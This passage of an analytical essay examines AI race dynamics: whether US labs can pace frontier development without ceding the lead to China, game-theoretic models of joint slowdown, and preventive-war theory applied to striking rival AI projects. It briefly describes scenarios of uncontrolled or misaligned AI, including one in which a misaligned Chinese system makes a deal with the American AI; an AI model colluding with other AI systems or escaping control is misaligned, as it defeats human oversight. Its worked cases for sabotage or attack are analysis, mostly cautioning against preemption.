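In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate and stresses that the figures for the waiting periods are very uncertain.

A two-week delay would use up little of Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers, who are about six months behind. But it could use up almost all of its lead over OpenAI, which matched Mythos Preview in 16 days. A company acting alone therefore has far less time for caution than American companies acting together, which is the main reason for Amodei's second step.

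### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and he rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Critics such as Leavy (2026, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*) think even the slower pace would help Beijing. If Chinese developers carried on unaffected, a delay of a year or two would be longer than today's lead.

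Amodei's answer relies on other ways of holding China back, above all export controls on chips. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead and should not squander their advantage in computing power. The two positions are compatible if chip controls lengthen the lead and pacing uses some of it. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for by 2028 could cover a year's delay, but a six-month lead could not. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) otherwise criticizes Anthropic's strategy but agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

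Parrack makes the most detailed case that the United States can slow down for safety without losing its lead for good. He argues that the advantage that matters is computing power, since the United States has about nine times as much as China but leads in research by only a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one at equal capability. It could slow down, use the spare computing power for safety, and pull ahead again later. At that ratio, regaining six months of lost progress would take about 13 months.

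Pacing might also slow development less than expected. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give laboratories time to improve their security.

The weak point in Parrack's argument is the conversion of chips into speed. If China pooled its computing power in one project while four American laboratories split theirs equally, each laboratory would have just over twice as much as the Chinese project but work only about 1.5 times as fast. If American laboratories were almost twice as fast, the gap should also have grown by several months a year, but Epoch AI has measured no lasting increase since 2023. Either computing power matters less than Parrack assumes, or Chinese developers make up for the shortage by copying.

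If copying is the explanation, a slowdown seems likely to use up less of the lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish homegrown Chinese capability, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States. The derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models in research.

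A six-month pause could affect two followers differently even if both were six months behind today and had been advancing as fast as the leader. One that relied entirely on its own work would catch up, while one that got half its progress from new American work would still be about three months behind.

But a follower can still get American help after the leader pauses, by distilling the leader's existing model, using it to write code, and running smuggled chips. Distillation becomes less useful as the follower approaches the leader's level, and the follower then has to rely mostly on its own research. In the formula above, *u* may therefore be close to zero at first and rise later. A leader that pauses without restricting access to its best model could lose most of its lead before the follower slows down.

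For this reason tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation, which may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is easier to reduce than most other help. A leader could withhold one model and see how quickly followers improved before committing to a year's delay.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what the United States would lose if China moved ahead. He accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in models need not produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, it is unclear why the United States should expect to control it. A leader that exaggerates the harm of being overtaken will spend too little of its lead on caution.

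### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Amodei's worry that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but objects to letting the industry police itself. When the first essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position may favour rules that keep its competitors behind.

Amodei's proposals partly meet this objection, because outside evaluators would have employee-like access and the government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. But the steps Anthropic has taken so far are voluntary. If a competitor got within two weeks of it, Anthropic could lose its lead by waiting 14 days, and it could drop the wait.

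Lifland objects that the plan is too weak. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so domestic measures can't be enough while the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

China may be hard to persuade. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants Washington to seek cooperation on safety while maintaining export controls, and a government subject to those controls could easily see the offer as an attempt to keep it behind. The controls give the United States time to be cautious, but they may also make shared caution less likely.

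### Plans for leads of different lengths

Other writers start from the time available and ask what a leader could do with it. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out four plans for different levels of political will. Plan A relies on a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of around ten years. In Plan B, the US government makes American companies' lead a top priority, which gives them one to three years for safety. In Plan C, governments do little and the leading company spends much of its two-to-nine-month lead on safety. In Plan D, the company will not spend even that, so a small group of concerned employees does what it can with few resources.

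Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead is a safety margin. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could slow down to solve alignment problems during the fastest phase of progress, but with only a month or two it would have to press on. He recommended securing the laboratories quickly so that the country would not lose its lead to theft of their secrets before it needed that margin.

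In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading American company is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when staff find evidence that their best AI is misaligned. In one ending, the company slows down and returns to a weaker model that it can monitor better. The Chinese project builds a misaligned system, which eventually makes a deal with the American AI. The American company survives because it receives computing power from its American competitors, making up for part of the lost time.

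The AI Futures Project's later work, *AI 2040*, also has lettered plans, which differ from Greenblatt's. Lifland would first seek an international slowdown, called Plan A or Plan S depending on the agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would follow Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while also slowing China down.

| Plan | Time it needs | What it does if the time is missing |
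|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan A | About 10 years | Falls back on a lead protected by the US government |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1 to 3 years | Falls back on the company's own lead |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Falls back on a few concerned employees |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | Almost none | Uses only the cheapest safeguards |
| Aschenbrenner's safety margin | 1 to 2 years | Presses on with little room for mistakes |
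| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About 2 months | Pools American computing power |
| *AI 2040*, Plans A and S | Many years | Resumes slowly and tries to slow China |
| Amodei's pacing | An extra 1 to 2 years | Uses chip controls to hold China back |

A lead of about six months is enough for Greenblatt's Plan C and for the slowdown in *AI 2027*, but more ambitious plans need more time than that lead provides. The leader could gain the extra time peacefully through an agreement, or if the follower slows down on its own. If neither happens, the leader has to choose between being less cautious and holding its followers back. Slowing China down could mean anything from better chip controls to sabotage. The need for time to make its own AI safe can therefore push a leader towards preemption even if it can adequately defend itself against the follower.

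### Why hidden progress undermines a joint slowdown

A joint slowdown would let the leader be cautious without attacking anyone, but each side must believe the other is slowing down too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down together without government intervention.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than one. There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what safety can handle. Beyond that limit, there is an ongoing chance of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and that chance may stay constant or rise as capability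 moves further ahead of safety.

A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate *β* with its rival's. If both companies slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one slows, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the effective hazard, the constant risk of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual risk does:

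| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two values | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing by both whatever happens |

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two values are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, and a leader with a small lead is exactly at the safety limit. If the leader slows down, the follower races until it catches up. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe and slowing down was a good decision for the leader. If the follower will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial rate of profit, and racing is worth 0.3448 times that rate. This 1.5% difference is enough to make a profit-seeking leader race.

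The leader loses its whole lead in both cases. Whether this leads to a lasting slowdown or only a short period of safety depends on what the follower does once it catches up.

Secrecy makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose that a company can use a new model internally for *L* months before its rival sees it. If both have promised to advance at speed *g* and one secretly races, it gains a lead of

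*L*(1 − *g*)

before the other can react. If *g* is one half, a six-month lag allows a hidden lead worth three months of full-speed progress, while the six weeks for which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement would allow three weeks. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but by then the cheat has a lead that it can keep.

When the risk is between the lower and upper thresholds, joint pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails even with prompt disclosure, and above the upper threshold it can last however long the lag is. With the example's values, if the risk stays constant beyond the safety limit, raising it by a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.9, more than doubles the longest tolerable lag.

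These results depend on how large the companies believe the risk is. If the risk is high but executives believe it is low, they will race. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed however much the companies spend on it, and it leaves out attacks on a rival's data centres. It may be too pessimistic in one respect, because executives who care about harm to the public would find pacing more attractive than the model's companies do.

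Evaluators inside each laboratory could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Amodei's first step would then both check safety and give competitors less reason to fear that a rival was secretly speeding ahead. American companies could arrange it among themselves fairly quickly with government help.

China and the United States have no comparable arrangement, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using Washington's talks with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but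 neither government would learn from accident reports what the other's unreleased models can do.

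## When does a shrinking lead give reason to strike first?

If neither side believes that the other will slow down, a leader may consider stopping its followers while it is still ahead. States that expected a rival to overtake them have faced a similar choice for centuries. Political scientists have studied when such states prefer to fight, and much of their reasoning also applies to a lead in AI.

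### The fear of decline

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy traces the motive for preventive war to a state's expectations about four things: how fast its military strength will decline relative to its rival's, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win a war now with acceptable losses. Because the decline is relative, a growing state can still have this motive if its rival is growing faster.

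A permanent shift in power is more alarming than a temporary one. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy, in *Preventive War*, considers this the critical reason for its appeasement policy. A fast shift is also more dangerous than a slow one, because it leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. Even a small shift can provoke an attack if it takes the rival across an important threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 for this reason. The equivalent threshold in AI might be a system that can do AI research without people.

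Most declining states have other options, and many never attack. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. Bismarck compared preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. Levy points out that a very large advantage also weakens the motive to attack, because a weak rival poses no immediate threat even if it is growing.

### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

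War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a state's fear of decline is not enough to explain why it fights, since the rising state could offer concessions in return for peace.

A settlement requires the rising state to keep making concessions after it has become strong. By then it can refuse, and no higher authority can force it to keep its word. The declining state can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares such a settlement to arbitration between two companies, which saves both the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't ignore the decision and go to court anyway.

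A follower in AI might promise to share control of its future systems, or never to use them against the leader. Its government might be sincere, but a later government with much better AI could break the promise at little risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and considers such commitment problems even more dangerous than each side's secrecy about its strength and resolve.

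### How large and how fast must the shift be?

Powell works out when the rising state's promises become too weak to prevent war. Suppose that the leader and the follower divide a prize worth 1 every year. The model has four quantities:

- *δ* is the value of next year's prize relative to this year's. It is 0.9 if each year counts for 10% less than the one before.
- *B* is the value today of the prize in all years together, which equals 1/(1 − *δ*).
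- *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) is what the leader can expect to gain from a war that starts in year *t*.
- *M*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) is what the follower can expect to gain from the same war.

If the leader waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year. From next year on, the follower won't accept less than it could win by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most *B* − *δM*<sub>F</sub>(*t* + 1) to the leader, which will attack if *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) is higher. Rearranging gives Powell's condition for war:

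*δM*<sub>F</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*)].

The left side is how much the follower's strength grows in a year. The right side is what a war would waste.

Let *p* be the follower's chance of winning and *d* the share of the prize that war destroys. The follower can then expect *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*) from a war, and the leader (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*). Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, war destroys 20% of the prize, and the follower has a 20% chance of winning today. The whole prize is worth 10, attacking now is worth 6.4 to the leader, and a war would waste 2. The leader's decision depends on how strong the follower will be next year:

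| | Large shift | Small shift |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of winning next year | 60% | 30% |
| Growth in the follower's strength (left side) | 2.72 | 0.56 |
| What war would waste (right side) | 2 | 2 |
| Value to the leader of attacking now | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Highest value of waiting | 5.68 | 7.84 |
| Leader's better choice | Attack | Wait |

If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition becomes much simpler. Let Δ be the rise in the follower's chance of winning. The leader attacks if

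Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The follower's chance of winning has to rise by more than 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the prize, by more than 25 points if it destroys 20%, and by more than 67 if it destroys 40%. If war destroys half the prize or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance can't rise by more than 100 points.

The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose that the follower's chance still rises from 20% to 60%, but by ten points a year for four years. With *δ* at 0.9, the leader could get the whole prize for four years, worth 3.44 today, and a smaller share afterwards, worth 3.41. Waiting is then worth up to 6.85 to the leader, compared with 6.4 for attacking. A deal is possible because the follower has four years to make concessions before it is strong enough to stop making them.

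However, a slow shift reassures only a leader that discounts the future heavily. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, attacking is worth 64 and waiting at most about 54, even though the shift takes four years. Powell's condition does not hold in any year of this example, but the leader still prefers war, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for peace to break down. People who want to protect the very long-run future will therefore find little comfort in losing the lead gradually, because they care much more about the total loss than about its speed.

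### Applying the condition to AI

For an AI leader, the prize is influence over how the world uses advanced AI. The other quantities correspond to the lead as follows:

| Quantity | Meaning for an AI leader |
|---|---|
| The leader's chance of winning, 1 − *p* | How much its present lead would help in a contest of force |
| The yearly rise in the follower's chance, Δ | How quickly the leader is losing that advantage |
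| The share that war destroys, *d* | The cost of acting, including any war that follows |
| The value of next year, *δ* | How much the leader cares about the period after the follower catches up |

A small lead gives little reason to fight, because the leader loses little if it disappears. Suppose that the follower will eventually have an even chance of winning a war, and that war destroys 20% of the prize. A patient leader then prefers war only if its chance of winning today is above 75%, which means it expects that chance to fall by more than 25 percentage points. A lead of about six months over another nuclear power seems unlikely to give it such a high chance. The motive to strike first is strongest when a leader has a large advantage and expects to lose it quickly.

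*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that large and rapid shifts in economic power are "exceedingly rare". Automated research could make AI an exception, but it won't necessarily move power towards the follower. If the leader's research speeds up first, its lead grows and it has no decline to fear, unless a follower copies its best model. Copying it then could erase an unusually large lead within days.

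Concessions made in return for a follower's restraint can also shift power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which states bargain over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights. Small concessions that strengthen the rival only slightly need not lead to war. A single concession can lead to war if it raises the rival's chance of winning by about *d*/(1 − *d*) or more, where *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A leader might therefore be able to offer a follower a limited number of chips in return for inspections, but offering the weights of its best model would be much riskier.

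### The danger of an uncontrolled system

Powell's model covers a rival that becomes stronger and demands more, but not one that builds an AI system that nobody can control, which is the main danger in the case for preemption. The leader could accept a worse bargain from a stronger rival, but it can't bargain with a system that ignores agreements.

Suppose that the follower's power will grow only slightly, as in the right-hand column of the first table, but that there is a chance *m* that its system will destroy the prize next year. Waiting is then worth at most

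7.84 − 6.84*m*,

which falls below the 6.4 from attacking once *m* exceeds about 21%. An uncontrolled system can therefore give the leader a reason to attack even if the balance of power barely changes. The calculation assumes that winning the war removes the danger permanently. If another follower would build a similar system a few years later, the attack is worth less and *m* has to be higher.

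The follower would also lose everything if its system escaped control, so if it believed this was likely, it would have a selfish reason not to build the system. In ordinary preventive war, by contrast, a rising state has a selfish reason to break its promise once it is strong. The leader and the follower may therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the system is, and evidence could settle that disagreement more easily than a promise could settle a struggle for power. Such evidence doesn't help if the follower accepts the risk because it fears falling behind.

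### When nobody can see the shift

The model also assumes that both sides know how fast power is shifting. A leader that doesn't know whether it faces the large or the small shift in the first table should attack only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the shift is large. That much confidence would be hard to justify, since benchmark revisions have changed the measured American lead over China by several months.

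States have gone to war on bad evidence before. Levy notes that American leaders used fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main argument for war in 2003. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps expects the greatest danger in a long, ambiguous period before AI reaches human level, when governments could easily misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would see the risks more clearly. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed leads developers to cut corners on safety and security.

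Clearer information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and kept making concessions. It went to war after becoming fairly confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Similarly, inspecting a follower's safety work might reassure the leader if the work is careful, but would strengthen the case for attack if it is poor.

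### If the follower has nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons weaken the motive to attack by raising *d*. Suppose a strike on a follower's data centres destroys 1% of what is at stake if the follower doesn't escalate, and 90% if a nuclear war follows. With a 10% chance of nuclear war, the average loss is about 10%, and the follower's chance of winning has to rise by more than 11 percentage points to justify the strike. With a 50% chance of nuclear war, the average loss is about 46%, and the follower's chance of winning has to rise by more than 83 points.

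A follower's nuclear weapons also make the shift in power smaller, because better AI adds less to the security of a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities. But if the leader fears that the follower will build an uncontrolled AI system, those weapons deter an attack on the laboratory building it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of a shrinking technological lead is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how several senior officers wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared.

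In a classified 1948 memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued strongly for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. An earlier report, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States. On that view, destroying the force first is self-defence. In December 1947 an official board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reached a similar conclusion, reporting that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense." The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider changing national strategy accordingly and marked the relevant paragraphs for his attention.

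Truman rejected preventive war. He later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile gives two reasons why it never became official policy. Nobody could say what would justify it, since hostile speeches hardly seemed enough and even a Soviet bomb might not be. It also conflicted with the American ideal of never striking first.

There were also strong military doubts. American studies found that the Soviet Union could overrun much of Western Europe but would avoid a major war for several years. A May 1949 report for the Joint Chiefs estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. The historian Holloway notes that American planners at the time assumed such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. In Powell's terms, the United States could still expect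 to gain little from a war, despite its monopoly on the most powerful weapon.

The American nuclear monopoly didn't prevent Soviet challenges. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off land access to West Berlin, although it was well on its way to building its own bomb. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* calls this puzzling, since the Soviet government should have waited, by the usual logic of deterrence, until it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the monopoly gave the United States less influence than its supporters believed, losing it was also less of a disaster.

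American experts overestimated how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, they predicted that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb until 1952 at the earliest, and probably later. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Even after air samples confirmed it, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, preferred for a while to believe that there had been only a laboratory accident.

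The United States kept its advantage after its atomic monopoly ended. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. For most of the monopoly, the United States had few bombs and little ability to deliver them, so it was better able to carry out a preventive attack after the monopoly ended. Similarly, an AI leader's advantage in capability could be largest before it has any practical means of stopping a rival.

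The most prominent public calls for preventive war also came in 1950. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

President Eisenhower returned to the question of striking first in 1953 for a different reason. In a letter that Powell quotes, he accepted that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to war or dictatorship. Suppose a leader holds the whole prize but has to spend 40% of it every year on deterrence, leaving 60%. If it has an 80% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the prize, fighting would leave it with 64% on average and end the need for that spending. The same war would be a mistake if deterrence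 cost only 30%. An AI leader could face this choice if defending against its followers were permanently expensive, even if its lead were not shrinking.

The United States kept paying for deterrence. A president who had trusted the forecasts of those who wanted a preventive attack would have started a terrible war to prevent one that never came. This single case can't prove that waiting is always right, especially since the two countries later came close to nuclear war over Cuba. But it shows that people can be wrong both about when a rival will catch up and about what it will do afterwards. Misjudging the timing makes early action look wise, even though it can be disastrous if the rival would never have attacked.

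### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war. They apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent a monopoly. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

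The variables in Levy's and Powell's work suggest why the two motives might differ:

| Variable | Attack to preserve a monopoly | Attack to prevent a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's strength | Has AGI, and may be able to use it in the attack | Is behind, and may be much weaker |
| Size of the expected shift | Loses an advantage it already has | Fears an advantage that the rival may gain |
| Evidence of the shift | Knows what its own system can do | Relies on forecasts and intelligence about a rival |
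| Speed of the shift | Depends on how quickly followers can copy | Depends on the rival's progress, which it can't fully observe |
| Task | Has to stop every project that could catch up | Has to stop the leading project |
| Cost | Could include nuclear retaliation | Could include nuclear retaliation |
| Alternatives | Can spend its lead on defence, or share access | Can try to catch up, steal the system or negotiate |

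Most of these variables make an attack more attractive to a state that already has AGI. Levy also finds that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, though Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an important exception. But a state with AGI may have to stop several projects, and it has better alternatives.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that preventive war is likely. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible, whether by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research.

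Rendall and colleagues are less confident that this restraint would survive a crisis. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think a government would be especially likely to do so if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could set off such a crisis.

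The two papers agree that war is unlikely, but some of the reasons for restraint could weaken as AI improves. Skepticism about AI restrains governments less once AI is visibly speeding up research. Nuclear deterrence should last longer. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that governments act on what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it can do. If they feared that a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm them in a first strike, they could attack even if such a strike were impossible.

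Domestic politics can make leaders more or less willing to strike first. Levy points out that elected leaders face the political consequences of a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. People also tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a government that sees its lead disappearing may take more risks than usual.

A forecast that governments are unlikely to attack doesn't settle whether an attack would be justified, since governments can be too cautious as well as too aggressive.

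### Does a closing window justify an attack?

An earlier deadline for stopping rivals doesn't by itself make attacking them the better decision, though supporters of preventive action often argue that the leader has to act now because it can stop its rivals today but won't be able to next year.

States that acted on this reasoning have a mixed record. In 1904 Japan attacked Russia before Russia could strengthen its position in East Asia, and won. German leaders wanted war in 1914 partly because they feared that by 1917 they could no longer defeat Russia and France together. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected to become weaker. Germany in the First World War and Japan in the Second both suffered ruinous defeats. The attackers' chances of winning may have been shrinking in all three cases, but that did not determine whether war was a good idea.

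A simple example separates the deadline from the reasons for attacking. Suppose that an attack costs 30 units of harm and always works while the window is open. The leader doesn't yet know whether the follower's system is dangerous. If the window stays open until it finds out, it can attack only when necessary. If the window closes first, it has to choose without knowing. The average harm is then:

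| Threat | Window stays open | Window closes: attack now | Window closes: wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 100 units of harm | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% chance of 60 units | 12 | 30 | 24 |
| 40% chance of 100 units, but defences prevent half | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% chance of 100 units, with no other protection | 12 | 30 | 40 |

Attacking is the better choice only in the last row. In the first row the threat is not probable enough, in the second it is not severe enough, and in the third the leader can manage it by other means. The window closes in every row, so its closing can't explain the difference.

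An attack might lead to a nuclear war, with harm on a scale comparable to human extinction. This weakens the argument that extinction is so severe that even a small probability of it justifies an attack. The argument would also apply to almost any advanced AI project, including the leader's own if there were a small chance of losing control of it. A leader that accepts the argument would have to stop its own work as well, or explain why its system is so much safer than the follower's.

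The requirement that other means be inadequate is also hard to meet. The United States has not stopped the distillation of its models or the smuggling of its chips, and American laboratories have not secured their weights against capable states. Until a leader has tried measures against distillation, smuggling and theft, it can't show that only an attack would give defenders enough time. It might still run out of time before those measures took effect, but partly because it started them too late.

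Deciding whether to strike first is hardest when the evidence arrives after the best time to act. Many people think that Britain and France should have fought Germany in 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland and Germany was much weaker than it would be in 1939. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, argues that British leaders held back partly because they feared that force wouldn't solve the problem and would leave behind an unstable and illegitimate order. They also couldn't be sure what Hitler wanted. Powell recounts that in 1938 a senior British diplomat was still unsure whether taking Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia would be the first step in a wider expansion.

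An AI leader could face the same problem, since the best evidence about a follower's system may come only when the system is nearly finished. In the first row of the table, the closing window raises the average harm from six units to 20, even though waiting is still the better choice. The leader should therefore accept up to 14 units of added harm to keep the window open or learn the truth sooner. For example, it might offer chips in return for inspections, or share its safety tests with the follower and ask to see the results.

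## How long does stopping rival projects remain possible?

The period in which a leader can stop rival projects begins when it first has the means to do so. It ends when so many projects could build the dangerous system that the leader can no longer expect to stop them all.

Governments already have some means of stopping rival projects. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the US government can keep a domestic developer from offering a model. But Anthropic continued its research, and the United States has no such authority over a laboratory in Beijing. A company has no authority over its rivals, so it can stop them only if a government acts for it or if its own AI becomes powerful enough to do so.

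For such a company, the window may never open. Let *M* be the time it needs, after it can first build the dangerous system, to acquire the means of stopping others. Let *T* be the time until too many others can build the system as well. The window then lasts

*T* − *M*.

If *M* is 18 months and *T* is 12, the chance to stop rival projects ends six months before it would have begun. The United States came close to this situation during its nuclear monopoly.

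### How numbers close the window

Suppose that the leader can stop any one project with probability *p*, and that its success against one has no bearing on its success against the others. The chance of stopping all *n* projects is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls quickly:

| Number of projects | Chance of stopping all of them, at 95% each | Chance needed per project for 86% overall |
|---|---|---|
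| 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 98.5% |
| 30 | 21% | 99.5% |

A leader that stops 29 projects out of 30 has still failed if the last one builds a system that nobody can control.

If the leader has a 95% chance of stopping each project and wants at least an even chance of stopping them all, it can face at most 13 projects. If there are three projects at first and the number doubles every year, it passes 13 after a little over two years. With a 99% chance of stopping each project, the leader could face up to 68, which would give it four and a half years. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% therefore only about doubles the time available.

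These figures are optimistic because they assume that the leader knows about every project. If each project has a 10% chance of staying hidden, the chance of stopping all three falls to 63%, and the chance of stopping all 30 falls below 1%. The figures also assume that no new projects appear later. If three new projects appear every year for five years, the leader's chance of stopping all 15 is 46%.

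The calculation changes if the projects depend on the same chip suppliers. Suppose that cutting off the supply works with probability 95% and stops every project at once. The chance of stopping them all is then 95%, whether there are three or 30. If 30 projects had to be stopped independently, each with a 95% chance of success, at least one would continue 79% of the time. An average of one and a half projects would continue in either case, but with a shared supplier that average comes entirely from the 5% chance that all 30 continue. Since one uncontrolled system may be enough for a catastrophe, the leader is much better off with the shared supplier. If 27 projects shared a supplier and three had chips of their own, the chance of stopping all 30 would be 81%.

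### Why the number of capable projects grows

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability spreads even if nobody steals or copies anything. Cheaper chips let developers buy more computing power with the same money, and better methods let them get more performance from that computing power. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

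Cheaper training lets more projects afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets each project get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). In the paper's main example, a large investor reaches a capability first, followed by a medium-sized company, and by the time an individual can afford it, the large investor has moved far beyond it.

The performance effect makes the leader stronger, which may help it stop rival projects for longer, but the access effect shortens that time by increasing the number of projects it has to find and stop. If a system becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, every project that reaches that level is a danger, however far ahead the leader is by then.

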